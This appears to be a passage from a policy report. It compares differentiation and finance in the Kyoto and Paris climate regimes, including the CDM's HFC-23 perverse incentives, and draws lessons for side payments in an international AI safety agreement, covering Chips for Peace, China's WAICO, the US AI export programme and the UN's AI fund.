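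This carbon leakage is the clearest sign that exempting some countries weakened Kyoto's results. In a 2015 follow-up study, Aichele and Felbermayr found that the treaty increased the carbon contained in imports from countries without targets by about 8%. China joined the WTO in 2001, just before most rich countries ratified Kyoto, so some of the apparent leakage may be due to the growth of Chinese trade.

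If countries with share s of world emissions cut by a fraction d, and a fraction λ of the cut reappears elsewhere, world emissions fall by

s × d × (1 − λ).

If the countries with targets produce a quarter of world emissions and cut their own by 7%, world emissions fall by 1.75%, assuming no leakage. If half of the cut leaks, they fall by less than 0.9%. In the mid-2000s, growth in China alone added about 2% to world carbon dioxide emissions every year. Kyoto probably reduced emissions in the countries with targets, but too few large emitters had targets for this to change the world total much.

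### Paris: everyone joins and sets its own target

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 dropped the lists. Every party must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and replace it every five years with one that goes further. The agreement still refers to "developed" and "developing" countries but doesn't define them. It repeats CBDR and adds "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase from a joint announcement by the United States and China in November 2014. This wording allows a country's duties to change as it grows richer, but leaves each government to judge its own circumstances.

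| | Convention, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | Two lists of richer countries | A list with a target for each country | No lists |
| Who limits emissions | Annex I countries | 37 countries and the European Community | All parties |
| Who chooses the limit | Negotiators | Negotiators | Each government |
| Is the limit binding? | No | Yes | No, but submitting a pledge is |

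American domestic politics shaped this agreement too. On the last day of the talks, US lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. They feared that making the targets binding would require the Senate's consent. The French chair had the word changed to "should", calling the change a technical correction, and President Obama joined without a Senate vote.

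Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, and by 2025 Iran, Libya and Yemen were the only UN members that never had. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined on 19 February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026 (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program). President Trump is also withdrawing the country from the 1992 climate convention, effective 27 February 2027 according to the formal notice, *United States of America* (United Nations, 2026). The country is still a member of the convention, but its government stayed away from the November 2026 talks in Antalya. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that visiting Democrats promised to rejoin the Paris Agreement. Only members of the convention can belong to the agreement, so after February 2027 a new president would have to rejoin both. American lawyers disagree about whether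 the Senate's 1992 approval would still cover rejoining the convention.

The two American departures from Paris undermine the claim that differentiation kept the United States out of Kyoto. It left even though Paris had no lists, China had made a pledge, and the United States had chosen its own target. In 2017 Trump complained that the agreement let China increase its emissions for years, so removing the lists didn't end the complaint. But an American government that objects to limiting its own emissions will probably find any treaty unfair.

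The other members have not followed the United States out in large numbers, but many have been slow to submit pledges. Only 60 parties, under a third, had filed new ones by the end of September 2025, according to Global Issues' *New climate pledges do little to correct global warming projection, UN warns* (2025). About two-thirds of countries had done so a year later, according to UNEP's summary of its latest annual review in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

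The pledges are also weak. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), world emissions would fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 if countries carried them out in full. Returning warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after a temporary overshoot, would take a 45% cut. The pledges would lead to 2.6°C of warming this century, and current policies to 2.8°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The 2.6°C estimate is 0.3°C higher than a comparable one a year earlier, and the United States has since abandoned its pledge, according to Harlan's *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026).

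Governments don't always carry out even these pledges. In 2025 UNEP expected only seven G20 members to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. Nine, including Japan, Canada and Brazil, would fall short, and they would face no penalty.

Emissions have grown more slowly since the Paris Agreement, averaging 0.8% a year since 2016 compared with 1.7% from 1990 to 2015, Carbon Brief reports. In 2015, UNEP projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming under the policies of the time. How much of the improvement is due to the agreement is difficult to say. Solar panels and wind turbines spread faster than even optimistic forecasts predicted, and China's heavy industry could not have kept growing as fast as it did in the 2000s. UNEP finds that climate policies have reduced emissions, but governments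 might have adopted some of them without a treaty.

### When a modest treaty does more

Under Kyoto, a few countries had demanding obligations, while under Paris every country is expected to contribute something. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) uses game theory to compare the two approaches because, Harstad notes, two climate agreements are too few to learn much from directly. Building on work by Michael Finus and Stefan Maus, he concludes that shallow agreements can attract more members, because a member that is asked to do less also gains less by leaving.

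The FAO's ten-country example illustrates how large this effect can be. An ambitious coalition of m members requires each to remove 40 × m units of pollution, and it is stable only up to three members. A less ambitious treaty might require just 35% of that amount, or 14 × m units per member.

| Treaty | Members | Removed by each member | World total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 38,000 |
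| Ambitious | 3 | 120 | 57,200 |
| Modest | 10 | 140 | 115,500 |
| Full cooperation, unstable | 10 | 400 | 200,000 |

If all ten countries join the modest treaty, each receives 10 × 1,400 − 140²/8 = 11,550. If one leaves, the other nine reduce their efforts to 126 units each and the leaver receives 11,540, slightly less than if it had stayed. The modest treaty achieves about 48% of the possible gain, compared with 12% for the ambitious one.

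This example assumes that members do what they agreed to, which Paris does not ensure. Paris also lets each government choose its own target, whereas the modest treaty sets one for all. It therefore has the wide membership that the theory predicts, but no assurance of the results. An intermediate design, with modest binding limits for every large emitter and looser ones for poorer countries, might have done better than either agreement. It would have come close to what Byrd and Hagel asked for, but neither the United States nor China seriously tried to negotiate it in 1997.

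### Lighter duties in an AI agreement

An AI agreement that copied the UN's usual division between developed and developing countries would give China lighter duties than the United States. The Senate would almost certainly reject it, and with better reason than it had over climate in 1997, because China already builds frontier models. Lighter duties could be politically possible only if they went to states much further behind, while the United States and China accepted equivalent limits.

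Fixed lists would also go out of date faster for AI. China became the largest emitter about fifteen years after the Rio summit, whereas a Gulf state can build a data centre large enough to matter in two or three. An exemption that seems harmless when a treaty is signed could cover a frontier training site before the first review.

Self-set pledges could work for reporting incidents or funding safety research, where even a weak pledge helps a little, as it does for the climate. But in a training ban, one weak pledge could undermine all the others. If a country that hosts data centres pledged to allow only runs below 10²⁶ FLOP while every other member stopped at 10²⁴, developers could move their larger runs there.

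## Did climate finance change what countries did?

Many developing countries will carry out part of their Paris pledges only if somebody else pays. Climate finance is money that rich countries provide, or persuade private investors to provide, to help poorer countries cut emissions and cope with a warmer climate. The ozone fund paid the agreed costs of meeting treaty duties at particular factories, but most climate finance is not tied to a treaty duty.

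### The $100 billion promise

At the Copenhagen climate talks in 2009, developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, and in Paris they extended the promise to 2025. The promise applied "in the context of meaningful mitigation action and transparency on implementation", so donors expected something in return, but only from developing countries as a group. A country that missed its own target would not lose any money.

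The OECD tracks the total at the donors' request. Its figures include private investment that public money helped to attract.

| Year | Climate finance by the OECD's count |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion |
| 2023 | $132.8 billion |
| 2024 | $136.7 billion |

The OECD's *Developed countries materially surpassed their USD 100 billion climate finance commitment* (2024) reported that donors first met the goal in 2022, two years late. With the later figures from the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), the total over the five years was $558 billion, so on this count donors more than made up for the years they missed.

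Many recipients reject the OECD's count, mainly because it includes loans at face value. Suppose a country borrows $100 million at 2% interest and repays it after 20 years, when a commercial lender would have charged 6%. Discounted at 6%, its repayments are worth about $54 million today, so the loan contains a gift of about $46 million. The OECD counts $100 million, and would count the same amount if the loan carried the commercial rate.

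Public climate finance came to $106.2 billion in 2024, but just under $30 billion of donors' money was grants, according to Climate Action Network's *OECD Climate Finance report* (2026). The campaign group says countries hit by climate disasters are having to borrow more. Loans are reasonable for a solar farm, which can repay them by selling electricity, but much less suitable for a sea wall, which earns no revenue.

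Critics also complain of double counting, since donors can report the same dollar as ordinary development aid and as climate finance. The 1992 convention promised "new and additional" money but did not specify what it should be additional to. Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks the main funds, notes that climate finance still has no agreed definition or consistent accounting. In 2015 India's finance ministry accepted only $2.2 billion of the $62 billion the OECD had counted for the previous year. A Reuters investigation in 2023 found that donors had reported a coal plant in Bangladesh and chocolate shops in Asia as climate finance.

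The poorest countries received little climate finance, however it is counted. Low-income countries got $9.6 billion in 2024, or 7% of the total, while lower-middle-income countries got 39%, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. Larger economies have more emissions to cut and are better able to repay loans.

### A larger goal and smaller budgets

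At talks in Baku in November 2024, countries set a new climate finance goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called for $1.3 trillion a year from all sources, including private investors. India's delegate called the deal an "optical illusion".

Climate finance would have to grow about 7.4% a year from its 2024 level to reach $300 billion, but looser counting rules make the goal easier to reach. *International Climate Finance Goals*, by the American environmental group NRDC, explains that the old goal included only developed countries' share of lending by multilateral development banks such as the World Bank, while the new one can include all of it. These banks provided $103 billion to low- and middle-income countries in 2025, and developed countries' share is around 70%. The change could therefore add about $30 billion to the total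 without any donor paying more.

Since Baku, several donors have cut their budgets. Total development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest annual fall on record, and the United States accounted for 70% of it, according to NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026). In April 2026 donors pledged $3.9 billion to the Global Environment Facility, its lowest replenishment in 20 years. Two months later the World Bank, under American pressure, dropped its target of devoting 45% of its financing to projects with climate benefits.

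The Green Climate Fund, the largest of the UN's climate funds, lost pledged money from two major donors. The United States cancelled its remaining pledges in 2025, but it had never signed agreements to pay them, so the fund had not relied on the money. Britain had signed an agreement to pay its 2023 pledge of £1.6 billion, and the fund had budgeted for it. In May 2026 the British government told the fund that it would halve that pledge.

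New pledges have fallen even more sharply than current spending. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) found that donors' new multi-year pledges came to about $12 billion a year, down from roughly $40 billion. Germany, France and Japan had not announced theirs, so part of the fall may be due to delayed announcements. Development banks raised their climate finance by 21% in 2025, to a record level. But they give a smaller share of it as grants than governments do, so recipients may get more money but have to repay a larger share of it.

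Late and withdrawn payments have made developing countries less willing to trust donors' promises. Because the amount paid is disputed, even the extra money since 2022 has done little to restore that trust. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance at the November 2026 talks in Antalya.

Still, this distrust has changed little of what countries do. No developing country has left the Paris Agreement over unpaid money. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for a campaign group that often sides with developing countries, reports that many of those countries were willing to accept the final text despite its weakness on finance. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected it because it said too little about fossil fuels. A country that builds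 solar farms because they are cheap will keep building them even if it is angry with donors, whereas one that admits foreign inspectors in return for money could easily stop.

### Pledges that depend on support

Under the Paris Agreement, a country can divide its pledge into an unconditional part, which it will carry out anyway, and a conditional part, which depends on money, technology or training from abroad. Pauw, Castro and colleagues examined 168 pledges in *Conditional nationally determined contributions in the Paris Agreement* (2020). Their summary of the study, *Uncertainty about conditional NDCs heightens risks to the Paris Agreement* (Climate Policy, 2019), reports that 136 were at least partly conditional and that countries often failed to define the conditions well.

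The parts of countries' pledges that depend on support are small compared with world emissions. UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025) estimated that the 113 parties with new pledges would emit 32.7 billion tonnes in 2035 if they carried out only the unconditional parts, and 31.4 billion if they carried out everything. Full support would lower their emissions by about 4%. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) reported that in the UN's next count, which covered 154 countries, the pledges would reduce world emissions by 6% between 2019 and 2035, or by 9% with the conditional parts. China and the EU, two of the largest emitters, attach no such conditions to their targets.

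It is hard to tell whether the promised support arrived, because nobody matches payments to conditions. The ozone fund has a committee that does this for factories, but the Paris Agreement has none to price a conditional pledge, find a donor and check the result. The totals suggest a large shortfall. Down To Earth's *The NDC death loop* puts the cost of 91 countries' conditional pledges at about $178 billion a year, more than all the climate finance that developed countries provided in 2022. Pauw and colleagues calculated that even if the whole $100 billion were spent on carrying out pledges, it would cover only about 23% of the partly conditional ones.

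Ecuador made one of the clearest conditional offers in 2007, when it proposed to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park if other countries paid $3.6 billion, roughly half of what the oil would earn. By 2013 it had received only about $13 million, and the government cancelled the plan and opened the area to drilling. In 2023, 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the drilling, although no one was offering to pay for it.

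India shows why donors may doubt that a country's pledge depends on their support. In 2022 it pledged that half of its electricity capacity would come from non-fossil sources by 2030, with the help of technology transfer and low-cost foreign finance. It reached that level in 2025, mostly because solar power had become cheap and Indian companies and banks were willing to invest. Donors could not have known in advance how much of the effort they needed to pay for, as with the outsider that would have joined an agreement without payment.

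### Did the money lower emissions?

Studies of climate finance's effects on pledges and emissions have had mixed results. Countries that received more climate finance between 2015 and 2020 made slightly stronger pledges, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Carbon Pulse's *Climate finance linked to emissions cuts in developing nations, but effectiveness varies* (2025) describes a study that found lower emissions where finance was higher, mainly in economies well placed to adopt foreign technology. But a comparison of 74 developing countries from 2015 to 2021 found that those with more finance for emission cuts had higher emissions.

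These results may conflict because donors don't choose recipients at random. A fast-growing country with many new power stations offers more projects to fund, so finance and emissions can rise together even if every project works. A government's competence may also both attract more money and help it cut emissions faster. Statistical methods can control for income and past emissions, but not easily for a government's plans.

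Climate finance can also free up a government's own money for other uses. If a donor pays for a solar farm that the government was about to build, the government can spend the savings on a road or a coal plant. A completed solar farm therefore doesn't prove that the donor changed the country's emissions.

The effect of climate finance is easier to trace when a donor pays for a specific outcome. In 2009 Norway offered Guyana up to $250 million to keep its forests standing. "Evidence that a national REDD+ program reduces tree cover loss and carbon emissions" (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) compared Guyana with a weighted average of similar countries. It found that Guyana lost 35% less tree cover from 2010 to 2015 than it would have without the deal, and that losses rose after the payments stopped. The result comes from only one country, and a fall in the price of gold may also have affected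 it, because gold mining drives much of Guyana's forest clearing.

Donors can also pay directly for reporting, and the Global Environment Facility gives countries grants to prepare their climate reports. UNFCCC (2025) still found gaps and a lack of capacity in the first round of reports under the Paris rules. It did not compare countries by how much help they had received, so the grants' effect is unknown. Countries do want training, and in UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), about 35 of 64 made carrying out their pledges conditional on receiving it.

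General aid is therefore difficult to connect to compliance. Its defenders can reply that it was meant to buy participation, and NRDC describes extending the $100 billion goal as part of the bargain that secured the Paris Agreement. This is plausible, but Paris let every government write its own target, so joining required very little. That makes it weak evidence for paying countries to accept strict duties.

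### Paying by the tonne

Kyoto's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) tied payment to results much more closely. It let a country with an emissions target meet part of that target by paying for cuts in a country without one. A project in China or India, for example, could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that it kept out of the air. A company in Europe could buy the credit and emit one more tonne.

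The number of credits depended on a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions.

The cut in India balances the extra emissions in Europe if the baseline is right, but a baseline that is too high raises world emissions by the amount of the error. Suppose a wind farm earns 100,000 credits for replacing coal power, but its owner would have built it anyway. The credits don't reduce emissions in India, and they allow European companies to emit another 100,000 tonnes.

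Mistakes of this kind were common. In "Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?", Raphael Calel, Jonathan Colmer and colleagues looked for wind farms in India that received credits although they appeared more profitable than others that companies had built without credits. They found that at least 52% of the approved credits went to projects that companies would very probably have built anyway. Martin Cames and colleagues (2016) judged in "How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?" that 85% of the projects they analysed were unlikely to deliver real cuts as large as claimed.

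The wind-farm owners claimed credit for things they would have done anyway. The scheme also gave companies a reason to produce more HFC-23, which they were then paid to destroy.

### How HFC-23 became worth more than the refrigerant

HFC-23 is a waste gas from the manufacture of HCFC-22, a refrigerant. Under the rules of the time, one tonne of it counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries usually released it into the air, because no law required them to burn it.

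Burning the gas was very cheap, at around €0.20 for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. At a credit price of €10, destroying one tonne of HFC-23 cost about €2,300 and earned €117,000. A factory's profit from credits on each tonne of refrigerant was

w × 11,700 × (p − c),

where w is the amount of HFC-23 produced per tonne of refrigerant, p is the credit price and c is the cost of destruction.

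| HFC-23 as a share of refrigerant output | Credits per tonne of refrigerant | Profit from those credits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 117 | €1,147 |
| 1.5% | 176 | €1,720 |
| 3% | 351 | €3,440 |

A well-run factory could keep its waste rate fairly low, but it could double its profit from credits by letting the rate rise from 1.5% to 3%. It also had a reason to make refrigerant that nobody needed, because each tonne produced more waste gas that it could earn credits for destroying. Michael Wara (2007), in "Is the global carbon market working?", estimated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant.

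Making an extra tonne of HFC-23 and then burning it did not help the climate, but the credits for doing so allowed buyers elsewhere to emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. HCFC-22 also damages the ozone layer, so the Kyoto credits rewarded production of a chemical that countries were trying to phase out under the ozone treaty.

The CDM's designers had foreseen part of the problem. They admitted only factories that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, limited the refrigerant output that could earn credits, and capped the waste rate at 3%. Nineteen projects qualified, 11 of them in China and five in India. By 2010 these projects had received about half of all the credits the CDM had issued.

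In "Perverse incentives under the CDM", Lambert Schneider (2011) found that some plants produced less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for it, and more when they could again. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found a clearer case in Russia, under a sister scheme for countries with emissions targets. After the scheme's safeguards were relaxed in 2011, the plants they studied increased their production of waste gases to record levels.

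In 2010 the CDM's board stopped issuing credits to several plants while it investigated. The next year it lowered the maximum creditable waste rate from 3% to 1%. Few if any plants could get below 1%, so plants no longer earned more by letting the rate rise. Credits for the first 1% still earned them far more than their costs, so the EU barred these credits from its carbon market from 2013.

Wara had proposed the simpler solution of paying factories directly for the equipment and running costs. He estimated that this would cost less than €100 million, while the credits expected by 2012 would be worth €4.7 billion. Direct payment would have left donors about €4.6 billion for other emission cuts, and factories would have gained nothing by producing more waste.

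The CDM did get factories to burn HFC-23, a gas they had been releasing. World emissions of it fell by roughly a third between 2006 and 2009, as the projects got going. After credit prices collapsed, China subsidised destruction of the gas, and in 2016 India ordered its producers to burn it at their own expense. Emissions should then have almost disappeared, but Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020), in "Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions", found that they had reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. Overpaying factories had worked better than relying on governments' later assurances, though a ban with proper inspection might have worked better than either.

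A low baseline also gives little to countries that have behaved well. Guyana had cleared very little forest before 2009, so payments based on its own past would have been tiny. Norway agreed to a baseline well above Guyana's historical rate, so Guyana could clear more forest than before and still be paid. A fund that paid only for reductions in AI training would likewise offer little to a country with no frontier AI developers.

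A fund that bought back AI chips could repeat the HFC-23 mistake. If it paid $40,000 for each H100 taken out of use, and a used one cost $25,000, companies would buy chips to sell to the fund at a profit. Paying less than the market price, and only for chips registered before anyone announced the scheme, would remove that profit. The fund would then get mostly chips their owners no longer wanted.

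## What could be offered in AI, and what is on offer now?

A government that turns away a profitable data centre could be compensated with something other than cash. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines such rewards as forms of benefit sharing, meaning efforts to widen and speed up countries' access to the gains from AI. A donor can share the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns. Some governments may also want help with security or a voice in decisions. China, the United States and the UN have all made or proposed offers of this kind, but none of these offers is known to oblige recipients to limit dangerous AI.

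### Chips, access and money

Building AI takes computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods, and most countries are shortest of computing power. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu found in "AI Compute Sovereignty" (2025) that the big cloud companies rent out AI chips from data centres in only about thirty countries. India and Brazil would value chips because they want to train their own models, and the Gulf states because they need chips for their business of renting out computing power.

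A frontier state could provide computing power by subsidising chip purchases or by reserving time on its own clusters. After a dispute, a cluster's operator can cut off access the same day. Chips already delivered would keep working, although their owner will want newer ones within a few years. Companies already sell chips to buyers who have the money and an export licence, so the offer would help most where a government lacks one or the other. Training engineers costs much less, but the state cannot withdraw the training, and some of the engineers will emigrate.

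Companies already largely provide access to finished AI systems without a treaty. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.1. In November 2025 OpenAI gave users in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, and Google and Perplexity made similar offers through Indian phone companies, so a treaty that promised Indians a chatbot would add nothing. In the poorest countries, many people are still offline, and companies have little reason to connect them. The UN's telecommunications agency counted about 2.2 billion people offline worldwide in 2025. A donor could pay for internet connections, or for a medical assistant that works in Hausa.

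A company can cut off access to models it hosts within minutes, so that access is easy to make conditional. Members and outsiders can both use open weights, so releasing them cannot reward anyone for joining.

Any recipient can use money, and donors can pay it in instalments. It could come from taxes in frontier states or from the AI companies, for example through shares in them. In "The Windfall Clause" (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise now to give away part of any historically large future profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of profits between 1% and 10%.

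If world output is $120 trillion, a company earning $200 billion would owe 1% of $80 billion, or $0.8 billion. A company earning $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion. The promise costs companies almost nothing today, so it is easier to obtain but would do little for a government that has to cancel a data centre next year.

### Security help and a voice in decisions

Banks and power companies in Nairobi run much of the same software as those in New York, often with fewer people to fix it. Those in Nairobi need help more now that attackers can use freely downloadable models to turn newly published fixes into working attacks. Frontier developers could search a member country's critical systems for weaknesses and warn its government before attackers found them. Security firms sell part of this service, but they cannot sell early warning of what an unreleased model can do. However, the benefit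 is hard to restrict to members, since a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it.

Giving recipients a voice in decisions requires no money from frontier states, but it reduces their control somewhat. Recipients have a real say in the ozone fund, but would have little in MIRI's draft AI treaty. India, which objected to the two classes of member in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, might value a vote more than a grant. Laos might not, unless somebody also paid for staff to prepare its position. Other members can usually remove a vote granted by treaty only by amending the treaty, so recipients can rely on it more than on next year's aid budget.

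| Benefit | Who values it most | Who pays | Can the giver withdraw it? | Would markets supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and cluster time | Data-centre hosts and ambitious developers | Frontier and chip-supply states, or their companies | Cluster time yes, delivered chips no | Yes, for buyers with money and a licence |
| Access to models | Countries where companies offer little | Developers and donors | Yes through servers, no with open weights | Mostly |
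| Money | All, especially the poorest | Taxpayers or AI companies | Future instalments only | No |
| Security help | States with much to protect and few specialists | Frontier states and developers | Future help only | Partly |
| A vote | Middle powers such as India and Brazil | Frontier states, in lost control | With difficulty | No |

The most promising side payments are benefits that markets would not supply, such as cash and votes, because a state cannot get them by staying outside the agreement. But frontier governments find these the hardest to give up. Subsidised chips and model access are politically easier to offer because they bring customers to a frontier state's own companies.

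### Chips for Peace

In "Chips for Peace", a 2024 essay in the American legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe combines regulation with sharing AI's benefits. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies begin with three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety. They would share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also act together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments.

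Each commitment covers a weakness in the others. Regulation costs members money and slows their companies, and the shared benefits compensate them. Outsiders could still attract business with looser rules, so members would use their control of the chip supply chain to limit what outsiders could build. A country would then have two reasons to join, because it would gain technology as a member and have trouble getting it elsewhere.

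The strength of the first reason depends on what outsiders can get. Let b be the value of a member's benefits, c the cost of its duties, and s the extra safety it gains from its own membership. If it could obtain benefits worth b₀ without joining, it joins only when

b + s − c ≥ b₀.

Suppose that the benefits are worth 10 to a member, the extra safety is worth 0.5 and the duties subtract 3, leaving a net gain of 7.5. A state that could get only 2 outside would join, but it would stay out if a rival supplier offered 8 with no duties attached. The members would have to add 0.5 to match that offer, and the rival could then raise it.

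O'Keefe's plan looked stronger on this point in 2024 than it does now. American companies and their allies still dominate the supply of advanced chips, so outsiders have few other sources. Outsiders do have good alternatives for models, because anyone can download open models that are only months behind the frontier. An American-led group could therefore still offer chips as a reward for joining, but access to models would be a much weaker incentive.

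The plan also sends benefits mainly to poor countries with little to regulate, not to the chip suppliers and data-centre hosts that would bear the largest costs. O'Keefe's sharing commitment would make the group more generous and perhaps more legitimate, but compensating the Netherlands or the United Arab Emirates would require a separate bargain.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has moved furthest in building an institution. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according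 to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By November there were 38 founding members.

Ratification has only begun. China was the first country to ratify the agreement. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the Chinese legislature approved it on 6 November. Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026) reports that the Russian government accepted the agreement by decree and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing.

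Official accounts describe WAICO's aims in broad terms. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes an independent body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists more specific aims, including harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, supporting open-source AI, widening access to AI and promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" systems.

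None of these aims and functions is a safety duty like those in the draft treaties, such as a training limit or a duty to admit inspectors. A shared technical standard could one day include a safety test, and the organisation could then reserve its help for countries that adopted the standard. But its support for open-source AI would weaken that condition, because a country that failed the test could still download the models.

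The benefits also remain vague. At a press conference on 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, as Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reports. He named no budget. Capacity-building usually means training officials and engineers, and China has run workshops of this kind for developing countries since 2024. These workshops cost little and help a small ministry, but they would not persuade a state to give up a data centre.

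In return, China gets mostly diplomatic benefits. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that the AI race is leaving behind. A country that joins WAICO supports that claim and gains a seat in a body that may write technical standards. None of the signatories named in these reports is a major supplier of advanced chips. Many of the states WAICO has attracted would therefore add legitimacy to a safety agreement, but few could wreck one by refusing to join.

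### The American export programme

The United States is offering products through the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up in July 2025. The program supports groups of companies that sell complete packages abroad. Each package must include chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for uses such as farming or health care. Agencies including the Export-Import Bank can help foreign buyers with loans and guarantees.

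Most of this is ordinary trade. If a government borrows $500 million from an American agency to buy a data centre from American companies, the side payment is only what it saves compared with a commercial loan. At two percentage points below the market rate, it would save $10 million in the first year and less in later years as it repaid the debt. A cheaper loan would not help a country without a working electricity grid, because it could not use the data centre.

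The programme's conditions concern allegiance and security. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offers American technology to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". Export packages must comply with American export controls, which are mainly meant to keep advanced chips from China. The government has shown no wish to add participation in an international safety agreement to these conditions. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that his government rejected global governance of AI altogether.

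Chip sales to the Gulf show how much a supplier can ask for when the buyer has few alternatives. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 had agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

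These deals are the best available evidence that conditional access to chips can persuade data-centre hosts to accept real duties. Two rich states with large ambitions accepted foreign scrutiny of their computing in return for hardware. Dennis and colleagues expected frontier states to use benefit sharing in this way, to help enforce export controls and protect intellectual property. However, the duties protect American technology and would not prevent G42 from using its chips to train a dangerous model. A safety agreement could add a training limit to the same reporting system, but the buyers might demand more in return, since the limit would restrict their own plans as well as China's access.

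Some countries have accepted offers from both the United States and China. Kazakhstan's minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the American AI Opportunity Partnership in Washington in June 2026, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). About three weeks later he signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Signing one did not prevent him from signing the other, so Kazakhstan could take what both sides offered. If Washington had made its partnership depend on burdensome inspections, Kazakhstan could still have joined WAICO.

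### The UN's fund and Global Dialogue

The UN's main proposal is closer to the ozone fund, at least in being a single fund for many countries. In 2024 an advisory body to Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a global fund for AI and a network of training centres that would share expertise, computing power and data. That September, in the Global Digital Compact, UN members asked Guterres for ways to pay for capacity-building through voluntary contributions. He responded in 2025 with the report "Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity Building". At the New Delhi summit in 2026 he set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue.

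The advisory body had counted 118 countries that did not take part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. If the fund reached its target and divided the money equally among them, each would get about $25 million. At the price MIRI used, that would buy roughly 800 H100 chips and leave nothing for electricity or staff, so the money would not make any of them a serious competitor in AI.

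The same sum could pay for a small state to carry out lighter treaty duties, such as running a chip register and training customs officers, for years. It is about 13 times what the ozone fund has approved for the average country's plan under the Kigali Amendment. But the proposal doesn't tie the money to these duties. It is meant to narrow the gap between countries in their use of AI, and a government could spend its whole share on teaching programmers.

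Voluntary contributions would make the fund weaker than the ozone fund, where rich members owe a set share and some still paid late. An AI fund that relied on them would also compete with climate and health appeals for shrinking aid budgets. Companies might contribute, but they have more to gain from giving away their own products, which may bring them customers.

Other donors have started smaller schemes. France, several foundations and some companies launched Current AI in February 2025 with $400 million for public-interest projects. In November 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced $1 billion for AI in African countries. The country is itself a non-frontier state that a safety agreement might have to pay. It hopes to gain influence and markets in Africa, much as the United States and China do, and its offer gives African governments another source of help that is not conditional on restraint.

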